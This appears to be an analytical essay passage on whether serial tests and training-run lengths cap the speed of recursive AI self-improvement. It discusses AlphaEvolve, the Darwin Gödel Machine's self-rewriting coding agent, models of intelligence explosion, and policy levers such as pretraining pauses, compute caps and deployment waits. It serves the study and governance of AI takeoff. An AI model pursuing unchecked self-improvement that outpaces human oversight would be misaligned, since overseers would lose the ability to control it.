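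Larger batches reduce the number of training steps, up to a point. A gradient from a few examples is a noisy estimate of the best direction, and a larger batch makes it more precise. Once the estimate is good enough, extra examples add little. The batch size at which this happens is the critical batch size, $B_c$, which corresponds to the cut-off point in an evolutionary search.

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) uses an approximation from McCandlish and colleagues that a step with batch size $B$ makes $1/(1 + B_c/B)$ of the progress that a step with an unlimited batch would make, where $B_c$ is the critical batch size. The number of steps needed is therefore proportional to $1 + B_c/B$, and the amount of data to $1 + B/B_c$.

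| Batch size | Steps, relative to the minimum | Data, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of critical | 11 | 1.1 |
| Critical | 2 | 2 |
| Ten times critical | 1.1 | 11 |

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) recommends training near the critical batch size as a good compromise between time and compute. A larger batch can at most halve the number of training steps, while the amount of data processed grows almost in proportion to the batch size.

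Researchers usually estimate the critical batch size from how much gradients vary between examples. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured it more directly. They took partly trained language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, continued training copies of them with different batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that did no noticeable harm after 2 billion tokens. The usual method's estimates were too low by several orders of magnitude.

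The critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. Merrill and colleagues therefore started a new run with small batches and doubled the batch size twice. This run took 43% fewer steps than the original and produced a slightly better model.

The critical size was similar for both models. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) also found that it depends mainly on the amount of training data and hardly on the size of the model. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula fitted to earlier measurements,

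$$B_c = 22.91 \times D^{0.47}.$$

At this batch size, the number of steps grows like $D^{0.53}$, so a run with 100 times as much data needs about 11 times as many steps. Larger training runs therefore have more serial work even when the batch size grows with them.

### A worked example with a trillion parameters

The time per step has a minimum too. A language model consists of layers that work one after another, first forwards to make predictions and then backwards to calculate the gradient. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a simplified model with $n$ blocks, each of which needs two matrix multiplications in each direction. If a multiplication, including communication between chips, takes at least $\tau$, a step takes at least $4n\tau$, and

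$$\text{training time} \geq \frac{D}{B} \times 4n\tau.$$

They assume 100 blocks, batches of 4 million tokens and a $\tau$ of 9 microseconds. About half of $\tau$ is the shortest time they measured for a multiplication on one GPU, and the rest allows for network communication. A step then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.

A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter (a common rule of thumb), needs 20 trillion tokens of training data. With a batch size of 4 million tokens, the run has 5 million steps and takes at least 5 hours. With a batch size of 17 million tokens, the minimum would be 72 minutes.

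Real runs take much longer because each step needs so much arithmetic, about $2.4 \times 10^{19}$ operations in the example. This takes 1.5 seconds on 20,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs running at 40% of their maximum speed. The next table shows the effect of adding GPUs at a batch size of 4 million tokens.

| GPUs | Time per step | Whole run |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1.5 s | 87 days |
| 200,000 | 0.15 s | 9 days |
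| 2 million | about 0.03 s | 1.5 to 2 days |
| Any number | at least 0.0036 s | at least 5 hours |

The first tenfold increase in GPUs makes the run about ten times as fast. After that, moving data within and between the GPUs starts to take longer than the arithmetic. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that for a three-month run, this happens above about $10^{28}$ operations, and that a run of $10^{31}$ operations is impossible in that time with any number of GPUs. In their simplified formulas, both limits are proportional to the square of the duration. The run in this example, with $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, would therefore start to use its GPUs less efficiently if it had to finish in under about ten days.

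The ten days could easily be three or thirty, because the estimate of $10^{28}$ is uncertain by a factor of ten or more. Larger batches would allow shorter runs, as would models with fewer, wider layers, but nobody knows how far designers can go in that direction without making the models worse.

A training run's evaluation latency depends on how GPUs are grouped into workers. If a worker is a group of 20,000 GPUs, adding a second group as a separate worker doesn't speed up a run on the first, but combining ten groups into one worker could shorten the run from three months to about nine days.

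### Computations that have to happen in order

The calculation above covers training on existing text, which a model can process in parallel. A model has to write new text one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 96 layers and a text of 32,768 tokens. In training, the forward pass through the whole text takes 96 serial steps, one per layer. Writing the text takes 96 serial steps for every token, or more than 3 million in total.

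When a model learns from its own answers by reinforcement learning, each round takes at least as long as writing the longest answer. If the model writes 100 tokens per second and the longest answer in each round has 32,768 tokens, that is about five and a half minutes per round and almost four days for 1,000 rounds, even with a separate GPU for every answer. Updating the weights while some answers are still unfinished would reduce the waiting, but those answers would come from an outdated model.

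The hypothesis is that progress on many important machine learning problems requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if a network of reasonable size can solve it with a number of layers that grows much more slowly than the problem's size, roughly as a power of its logarithm, and inherently serial otherwise.

One of their examples is a row of cells in which eight simple rules determine each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. A computer generally has to work through the first 999 changes to find out what the row looks like after 1,000. Predicting the motion of many colliding particles generally has to be done step by step too, and they argue that the same is true of long chains of decisions and mathematical reasoning.

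A network can sometimes do the same work in fewer layers, but it may need to be exponentially wider, much as the evolutionary search needed about $(1/p)^k$ candidates to find $k$ improvements at once.

The theory is about the hardest cases of a problem, so typical cases may have shortcuts, and a parallel method may find an approximate answer that is good enough. The theory also assumes that some problems that computers can solve in a reasonable time are inherently serial, which most experts believe but nobody has proved.

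The theory also covers only models that have finished training. Liu and colleagues tried to extend it to training but could neither find nor prove suitable theorems. Their results therefore don't show that training needs a particular number of steps, or that a search for learning algorithms needs a particular number of generations. The results do suggest that some fitness tests, such as those in which an agent acts in a long simulation, will stay slow however many machines are available.

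### AlphaEvolve and Google's own systems

Google's AlphaEvolve has completed parts of a real turn of a self-improvement loop. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) used the system to speed up a kernel, a small program that does one kind of calculation on a chip. This kernel multiplies matrices during the training of Gemini, the family of language models that writes AlphaEvolve's proposals. The search timed each candidate on real chips and found a version that was 23% faster on average.

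Training Gemini then took 1% less time, which is less than a day in a 90-day run. The overall gain was much smaller than the kernel's because, judging by the two figures, the kernel accounted for only about 5% of the training time.

AlphaEvolve's search took days. Engineers had previously needed several months for such work, or "weeks" according to Google DeepMind's announcement (2025). But Novikov and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that the feedback loops for improving the next version of AlphaEvolve were "on the order of months", with moderate gains. Most of the delay must therefore come from later stages, such as training and releasing the next Gemini model.

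This improvement made it faster to produce the model that does the searching, but did not make that model better at searching. The same is true of AlphaEvolve's other contributions to Google's systems:

- A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. This allows more tests at once but doesn't shorten any of them.
- Part of the code that runs a language model became 32% faster. If the models that write AlphaEvolve's proposals used this code, it would shorten the proposal stage.
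- A simpler circuit went into the design of a future chip. Designing a chip often takes years, so this benefit takes the longest to return to the search. Other design tools also found the same simplification.

Novikov and colleagues suggest a more direct connection, in which the next Gemini model learns from AlphaEvolve's results. They also mention an evolutionary method by Surina and colleagues that keeps training the proposing model during the search. That could make each turn of the loop much shorter, because it wouldn't require an entirely new model.

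Slow tests can also slow the inner search. According to Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve needs so few candidates that it can use about 100 compute-hours to test each one, but unless many machines share a test, the search has time for only a few mutations in a row. One of its improvements to a method for finding faster matrix multiplication took 15 mutations. If each mutation had needed a 100-hour test, running the tests one after another would have taken about two months on a single machine, or 15 hours if 100 machines could split each test perfectly.

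People add further delays. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The main run tested about 2,500 designs. But the team usually set up the problem, did a small run, found out why the results were worse on new data, and then started a larger run, which often revealed new bottlenecks. Each step had to wait for the one before. The resulting probes did not improve AlphaEvolve itself.

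### Turns without training

The Darwin Gödel Machine had much shorter turns because it left out training. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a simple coding agent, made up of a language model and a program that gives it instructions and tools. The agent rewrites its own program, and the new version takes a coding test and joins an archive. Any version in the archive can become the parent of the next one, but a version is more likely to be chosen if it performs better or has been chosen less often.

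In the main experiment, the system created 80 new versions, two at a time, over about two weeks and at a cost of about $22,000. If the pairs ran one after another, there were 40 rounds of a little over eight hours each. The share of problems solved on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%.

Testing was probably the slowest stage, since it used most of the money. A test on 60 problems cost about $350, and the whole experiment cost an average of $275 per version. Zhang and colleagues had already shortened testing by giving every version ten problems first, then 50 more if it could still edit code, and another 140 only if it was among the best.

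Here, the search improved part of itself, because each new version of the agent could write later ones. This seems to have helped. When the original agent wrote all the changes, the results improved at first but soon levelled off. However, that experiment cost less than half as much, so the two did not use equal amounts of compute.

The language model stayed fixed, as did the separate model that analysed failures and suggested improvements, and the agent could not change how the system selected parents. Zhang and colleagues leave training a new language model to future work because it would take far more compute. Training one would also add the slowest stage of the turn in the first table.

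The improvements still worked with a newer language model. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the problems and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. A loop could therefore improve the agent's program over many short turns before a new model arrives, and at least some of the gains could carry over.

Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also change the procedure by which they modify themselves (*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, 2026). Live-SWE-Agent shortens the turns further by changing its own tools while working on a software problem, so it can use an improvement within the same task (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026).

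### Fast training runs for small models

In searches that improve the training of small language models, a test can take minutes. In Yan and colleagues' NanoGPT search, a training run took less than two and a half minutes, so about 600 could run one after another in a day. When tests are this short, running fewer of them saves little time. Gao and colleagues needed 31 fewer experiments when they used a team of agents, which would save about two and a half hours if each experiment took five minutes.

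In at least some of these searches, most of the time went to training the small model that the search was trying to improve. The models that wrote the changes stayed the same. To complete a turn of the loop, someone would have to show that the changes also help large models, train a large model with them, and use it to write the next proposals. The first two steps could take weeks or months, so saving a few hours in the small experiments would hardly shorten the turn.

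### How long frontier training runs take

The research group Epoch AI estimated that training time grew by about 40% per year across 38 of the largest language models released since 2020. It also calculated that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer who starts later with better chips and algorithms can overtake them.

On this trend, training times would reach the nine-month limit in about May 2027, and a frontier run in December 2026 would take about seven and a half months. But the estimated date for reaching the limit ranges from August 2025 to September 2029. If it is September 2029, a frontier run in December 2026 would take about three and a half months.

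Training is probably the longest stage of a turn that includes a new frontier model. It also changes the model that does the searching, if the developer uses the new one for that. Training runs are still below the estimated physical limits on compute. Epoch AI put the largest run it knew of, for xAI's Grok 4, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, a twentieth of the level at which a three-month run would start to use its GPUs inefficiently.

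By the formulas in the worked example, a run of that size could finish in about 20 days with little loss of efficiency, and the minimum is about ten hours. Developers let such runs take months mainly because they have a limited number of chips and can train a better model by using them for longer. If shorter turns became valuable enough, developers could use more chips per run or train smaller models.

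## Whether serial tests limit the pace of self-improvement

Frontier training runs take months mainly because chips are scarce, so slow turns today don't show that serial tests are what limits the loop. The argument that they would limit it is stronger, because it applies to a company with any amount of compute. It has four premises:

1. An improvement has to pass a test before other improvements can build on it.
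2. A test has a minimum duration, which extra workers do not shorten.
3. The gain from one turn grows slowly with the number of workers.
4. Large improvements take many turns.

Together they imply

$$\text{pace} \leq \frac{\text{largest gain per turn}}{\text{shortest turn time}}.$$

If a turn takes at least 30 days and raises the efficiency of AI systems by at most 20%, only twelve turns fit into a year, and efficiency can grow at most about ninefold in that time, however much the company spends. The formula is hard to dispute, so the disagreement is about how large the gain per turn can be and how short a turn can be.

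### Building on changes before testing them

Researchers can sometimes test a whole series of decisions at once. Testing ten ideas for changing a learning algorithm one at a time takes ten rounds, but 1,024 workers can test every combination in a single round and keep the best. Twenty ideas would need about a million workers, because each additional idea doubles the number of combinations. All the ideas also have to exist at the start, which excludes any that researchers would think of only after seeing earlier results.

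Another way to save time is to guess the result of a test while it is still running, so that another worker can start the next test immediately. If ten workers run a chain of ten tests this way, an average of 6.5 tests are useful when each guess is right 90% of the time, but only two when each is right half the time. Running an ordinary wide generation amounts to guessing that every mutation will fail. When one mutation in 10,000 helps, that guess is almost always right, so thousands of workers can search nearly as efficiently as one.

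Developers can also adopt many changes without testing each one, then test them all together. If each of 20 changes has a 90% chance of being harmless, all 20 are harmless only 12% of the time. But if a single change causes a bad result, developers can find it in about five more tests by removing half of the possible causes each time, so 20 changes take about six rounds of testing instead of 20. This works less well when several changes are harmful or when changes affect each other.

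An AI system that could reliably predict test results would need few tests of any kind. Such prediction is currently hard, as the crossing error curves of the 11 optimisers showed.

### Making the tests shorter

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that more compute lets a company run more streams of experiments, but only technological advances, such as faster chips, can shorten each stream. A chip that halves the time per step would halve the length of every test. Since designing a chip often takes years, faster chips can't speed up a self-improvement loop much within its first few months.

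Better learning algorithms can shorten tests sooner. In the NanoGPT contest, people and AI systems cut training time so much that about 19 tests now fit into the time one used to take. This considerably weakens the argument that serial tests limit the pace of self-improvement, because a loop that finds better algorithms also finds ways to shorten its own tests.

So far, developers have mostly used such efficiency gains to train better models rather than to finish training sooner. This choice is central to a debate about retraining. If each round of self-improvement needs a new training run of several months, only a few rounds can fit in a year. But a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. The table shows a company's options after a fourfold gain if its last run took 90 days on the same chips.

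| Use of the gain | Length of next run | Effective training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Better model only | 90 days | 4 times as much |
| Some of each | 45 days | twice as much |
| Shorter run only | 22.5 days | the same |

A company that chose the middle option every time would have runs of 90, 45, 22.5 days and so on, all of which would fit into 180 days. It would also have to find each fourfold gain in half the time the previous one took. This is possible only if doubling a model's effective training compute makes it at least twice as fast at research, and nobody knows whether that is true.

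Better algorithms also lower the physical minimum. In the earlier trillion-parameter example, an algorithm that reached the same result with a quarter of the operations would cut the shortest efficient run from about ten days to five.

Developers can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch, by training it further or by giving it better tools, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The need to retrain therefore slows the loop but doesn't prevent it from accelerating.

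### More workers, better ideas and faster thought

Returns to extra workers are roughly logarithmic in theory, but the number of workers can grow as the loop runs. Suppose one change in 10,000 helps, each helpful change raises efficiency by 1%, and 10,000 workers find about one such change per turn. At that pace, a 10,000-fold gain in efficiency takes 926 turns. If higher efficiency also lets the same chips run proportionally more workers, the number of workers reaches 100 million by the end, enough to find two helpful changes per turn. The same gain then takes about 640 turns.

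Logarithmic returns allow only slight acceleration. They allow none if helpful changes become rarer as fast as the number of workers grows, because each turn then still produces about one helpful change.

Better proposals help much more. If one change in 100 helped, the original 10,000 workers could immediately find two helpful changes per turn. Trammell describes a similar effect, in which each copy of an AI system develops better judgement about what to try. He adds that AI researchers could eventually be more varied than a human team, although copies of one model currently share the same biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

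AI systems could also think faster, which is different from having more copies. If a research cycle takes ten days of reasoning and one day of testing, a model that reasons 100 times as fast finishes it in 1.1 days instead of 11. When each step of the reasoning depends on the one before, 100 copies at the original speed still need 11 days, though they can work on 100 problems in that time. This is the main argument for expecting the serial speed of thought to matter more than the number of copies.

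If the reasoning takes one day and the test takes ten, a model that reasons 100 times faster saves only 9% of the time. It could keep reasoning during the test, and ten days at that speed equal almost three years at the original speed. This might lead to a much better next test, but only if existing results contain enough information. Faster reasoning should therefore help most in fields where a test takes seconds, such as mathematics and much of software, and less in the search for learning algorithms.

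### A few large steps

The least certain premise is that large improvements take many turns. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two innovations, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and data, account for most of the gain in training efficiency since 2012. A loop that found two more innovations of this size could make a large improvement in two turns.

But both came after years of other people's experiments. An AI system might need many small tests to find the next Transformer and then a long one to confirm its value. The short lines of descent in the earlier searches are also mixed evidence, because nobody could tell in advance which steps would succeed.

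### A limit on speed and a limit on acceleration

A minimum turn time limits how many turns of self-improvement fit into a year. Turns can still get shorter until they reach that minimum, and the pace at that point can be very high.

Suppose the first turn takes 30 days and every later turn takes 0.9 times as long as the one before. The total length of all turns is

$$\frac{30}{1 - 0.9} = 300 \text{ days},$$

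so an endless number of turns would fit into 300 days. This is physically impossible, but it is what models of runaway progress describe when they leave out minimum durations. Now suppose that no turn can take less than three days. The first 22 turns take about 270 days, almost exactly as before. From then on, the rate is constant at about 120 turns a year, ten times the initial rate.

The next table shows how much progress different turn times allow. The 127-day turn comes from the invented example in the previous section.

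| Turn time | Turns per year | Growth in a year with 5% per turn | Gain per turn needed for tenfold growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127 days | 2.9 | 1.15-fold | 123% |
| 30 days | 12 | 1.8-fold | 21% |
| 3 days | 122 | 380-fold | 1.9% |

If each turn of a loop at the three-day minimum adds a constant 5%, the loop no longer accelerates, but the gains still compound to 380-fold growth in a year. Serial tests can therefore prevent endless acceleration but still allow a pace that people would find very hard to keep up with.

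The gain per turn could also change. If it started at 5% and each turn added 1% less than the one before (5%, 4.95%, 4.9% and so on), total growth would level off at about 140-fold, however short the turns were. Diminishing returns would then set the limit, and tests would affect only how soon the loop reached it. If the gain per turn kept growing instead, progress would keep accelerating even with turns of constant length. A limit on acceleration therefore requires the premise that gains grow slowly as well as the one about test duration.

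A wait can also slow a loop well before any turn reaches its minimum length. Suppose the speed of research is proportional to the quality $x$ of the AI system doing it, and that this system is always $d$ months old because training and checking take that long. Then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r\,x(t-d),$$

where $r$ is the growth rate that the loop would have without a wait. The actual growth rate $s$ satisfies $s = re^{-sd}$. With a wait of four months, this gives:

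| Doubling time without a wait | Doubling time with a four-month wait |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 14.5 months |
| 3 months | 5.1 months |
| 1 month | 2.7 months |
| 1 week | 1.5 months |

A wait that barely affects a slow loop greatly slows a fast one. When $r$ is large, the actual growth rate rises only roughly with the logarithm of $r$. Serial delays could therefore seem unimportant in today's data and still become the main limit later.

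### Trammell's ceiling on parallel research

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the conventional condition for runaway progress. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed amount of compute, total research effort grows in proportion to their efficiency. Progress then becomes infinitely fast in finite time if the returns to research effort are above 1, meaning that doubling research effort more than doubles efficiency.

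Most models of this kind include a penalty for parallel work, but the penalty sets no upper limit on the speed of progress. For instance, if that speed grows with the square root of the number of researchers, a million times as many researchers make progress 1,000 times as fast. They would complete a year's progress in less than nine hours, even if a single test takes a day.

Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, finds this implausible. His example is a team trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No matter how many of today's engineers join, the factory won't be twice as productive ten minutes later, because they have to identify, build and test improvements, probably over several rounds. With a good enough simulator, they could test many improvements in parallel, so the limit depends on the tools available at the time.

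He therefore adds a quantity called parallelization technology, which covers everything that helps researchers divide work, do it side by side and combine the results. It puts a ceiling on how much research effort a field can use at once. Effective research is whichever is smaller, the ceiling or the effort available. The result depends on how quickly the ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the research effort, the conventional result still holds.
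- If it rises more slowly than the effort but faster than the technological frontier, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose each doubling of algorithm quality doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, but also makes the next doubling 1.5 times as hard, which is the frontier's advance in this example. Suppose also that the ceiling equals the initial number of researchers and that the first doubling takes 12 months.

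| Rise in the ceiling with each doubling of quality | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times or more | 0.75 | 45 months |
| 1.7 times | 0.88 | 73 months |
| 1.5 times | 1 | 120 months |
| 1.3 times | 1.15 | 248 months |

In the first two rows, the time per doubling shrinks toward zero, at 48 months in the first row and 102 months in the second. The third row is ordinary exponential growth. In the last row, progress slows even though the number of AI researchers still doubles every time.

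Serial tests are one reason for the ceiling, and the difficulty of coordination is the other. A million AI researchers help only if they avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results. AI systems can do this more easily than people because new copies don't need years of training. They can start with the same weights and context, and can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this advantage to raise the ceiling sharply, but only once, when AI systems take over from human researchers. He doesn't expect it to remove the ceiling, and better coordination wouldn't shorten the tests.

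A company could not avoid the problem by running every possible experiment at once. Trammell gives the extreme example of a model with ten trillion parameters, each a single bit. Storing all $2^{10\text{ trillion}}$ versions with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. But nobody needs to test every version to find a good one, and how much a practical search loses by having fewer rounds is an empirical question.

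Trammell doesn't claim that the ceiling will prevent or even delay an explosion. He thinks tools for parallel work have usually improved fast enough that a lack of researchers was the more important limit. That might change if the number of researchers suddenly grew much faster, and almost nobody has measured how quickly the ceiling rises.

To test this, he proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training NanoGPT more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. Because every group starts from the same point, the comparison separates the effect of adding agents from the growing difficulty of the problem. Repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would show how much those tools raise the limit on what adding agents can achieve.

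Wang and colleagues' study of agent teams and AIRA2 have already run parts of this experiment. Both found no clear gain from adding workers beyond a certain number, but neither varied how long a test takes. NanoGPT runs are so short that Trammell's version would mostly measure coordination. Delaying every result by an hour could change that. A chain of about 600 tests a day would shrink to 23, and the loss of progress at each team size would show how much progress depends on serial tests.

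### A shortage of compute and a wait for results

Serial limits and compute bottlenecks have different remedies. If useful tests are waiting for free chips, a company is short of compute, and doubling its chips would almost double its pace. If every useful test is already running, doubling its chips would mainly add tests of little value, and the company would still have to wait for results.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied whether researchers' work can replace compute. They collected figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how the companies' mix of compute and staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. With $K$ for research compute, $H$ for staff, $w$ for wages and $r$ for the price of compute, their basic equation is

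$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma\ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}.$$

The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If $\sigma$ is above 1, adding a large number of AI researchers could greatly speed up progress even with a fixed amount of compute. If it is below 1, the fixed compute would limit how much they could speed it up, and runaway progress would require ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

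The same 27 observations gave two opposite answers. The basic equation gave an elasticity of 2.58. The estimate fell to −0.10 under the assumption that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, so that a given amount of compute allows fewer experiments as models grow. A negative elasticity is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that researchers can't replace such experiments at all.

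If labour and compute had equal weight, a thousandfold increase in labour would raise effective research about 330-fold with an elasticity of 2.58, and not at all with an elasticity of zero. Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company spent a third as much on it as on training every year. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because it fixes the number of large experiments a company can run.

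Neither version includes the time an experiment takes, so a company with unlimited chips would have no shortage in either. The estimates matter less directly for serial tests. If careful thought can replace many experiments, researchers can build on changes with less testing, but if every advance needs an experiment at nearly full scale, the important tests will also be long.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a compute shortage could delay AI progress. It assumes that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, and it forecasts the time horizon of AI systems. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes half the time. In its model, if compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. Using OpenAI's spending projections, the paper forecasts systems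 with a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029.

They say in a footnote that the theory leaves out the delay caused by training. AI systems do none of the research in their model, so adding a constant four-month delay would postpone each milestone by about four months. In a self-improvement loop, the same delay would lower the growth rate, as the table of doubling times shows.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration with a fixed amount of compute. He separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI systems can do, from progress in efficiency, the amount of research they produce per unit of compute on those tasks. If capability improves too slowly, people become the bottleneck on the remaining tasks. As capability grows, the same compute has to cover more tasks, so efficiency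 has to improve enough to make up for this.

Each kind has a return that must exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides its growth rate by that of research staff, and gets

$$\frac{0.92}{0.86} = 1.07.$$

He calculates the return for capability from the growth of time horizons and an estimate of how research work divides into short and long tasks. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do, and the return is 3.45. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of his simulations, which vary the uncertain inputs. He warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because the inputs are poorly known. The return for efficiency is the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations.

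A return of 1.07 would also lead to very slow acceleration. In the long run of the model, each doubling of cumulative research raises the growth rate by only about 5%. Tadepalli also leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, and he assumes that research produces better AI systems without delay. Serial tests would therefore reduce an already thin margin.

Davidson and Houlden (2025) are more optimistic about acceleration. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, they estimate that AI systems able to automate AI research would at first make software progress between two and 32 times as fast. Their median estimate for the returns to research is 1.2, and they put the chance of further acceleration at about 60%. They adjust for compute bottlenecks and for diminishing returns to parallel work, but they treat the latter as a penalty that grows smoothly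 with the number of researchers, which is different from a fixed waiting time.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Forethought's Parrack (2026) expects the United States to benefit from having about nine times as much AI compute as China, partly because more compute allows more AI researchers and more parallel experiments. Nine times as many chips could make research up to nine times as fast if a shortage of chips is delaying useful experiments, but the benefit could be much smaller if the extra chips only allow more parallel tests in each generation.

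At present, the shortage of compute seems to matter more. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to improving AI capabilities. For an example company that starts at 64%, they estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. The same forecasting group expects a much smaller effect from a delay in training.

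### Why a six-week delay might cost only two or three days

In November 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a large body of text. In a statement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

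The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a much smaller effect on progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the group's model the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The estimate assumes that research continues during the pause, which probably explains most of the result. The next run can start with six more weeks of discoveries, so the new model is late but better than it would have been. For this reason, annawang (2026) warns in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* that postponing training creates an "algorithmic overhang", a stock of improvements that no model has used yet.

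The way such models calculate progress may add to the effect. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes earlier models that multiply training compute by software efficiency to get "effective compute". A pause in training reduces only the training compute factor, while software efficiency continues to grow. In the formula, new algorithms raise the value of all training compute, including compute that a company used before it had those algorithms. In reality, the company gets most of the benefit only when it trains with the new algorithms.

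The company does lose the new model's help with research for six weeks. If the new model would make research 5 to 8% faster than the current one does, a 42-day delay sets research back by roughly two to three days.

If every training run had to wait for the one before, all later models would also be six weeks late, and the delay would set progress back by the full 42 days. The AI Futures Project's estimate therefore assumes that most progress doesn't require a strict sequence of large training runs, so it isn't independent evidence for that view.

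A wait that applies to every new model delays progress more than a single pause does. Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve future ones. Lifland reports that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. With the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

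Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and got similar results. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days. They attribute this to research continuing with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse. The wait applies to every new AI model, but the total delay in their results is only two to three times the length of one wait. If each AI model could be built only with the help of the one before, every wait would add its full length to the delay.

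elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would ideally combine such waits with a limit on research compute. The limit would slow progress at once, while they see the waits as more useful in the long term. The table of doubling times gives one reason to expect this, since a fixed wait slows a loop more when the loop would otherwise be fast.
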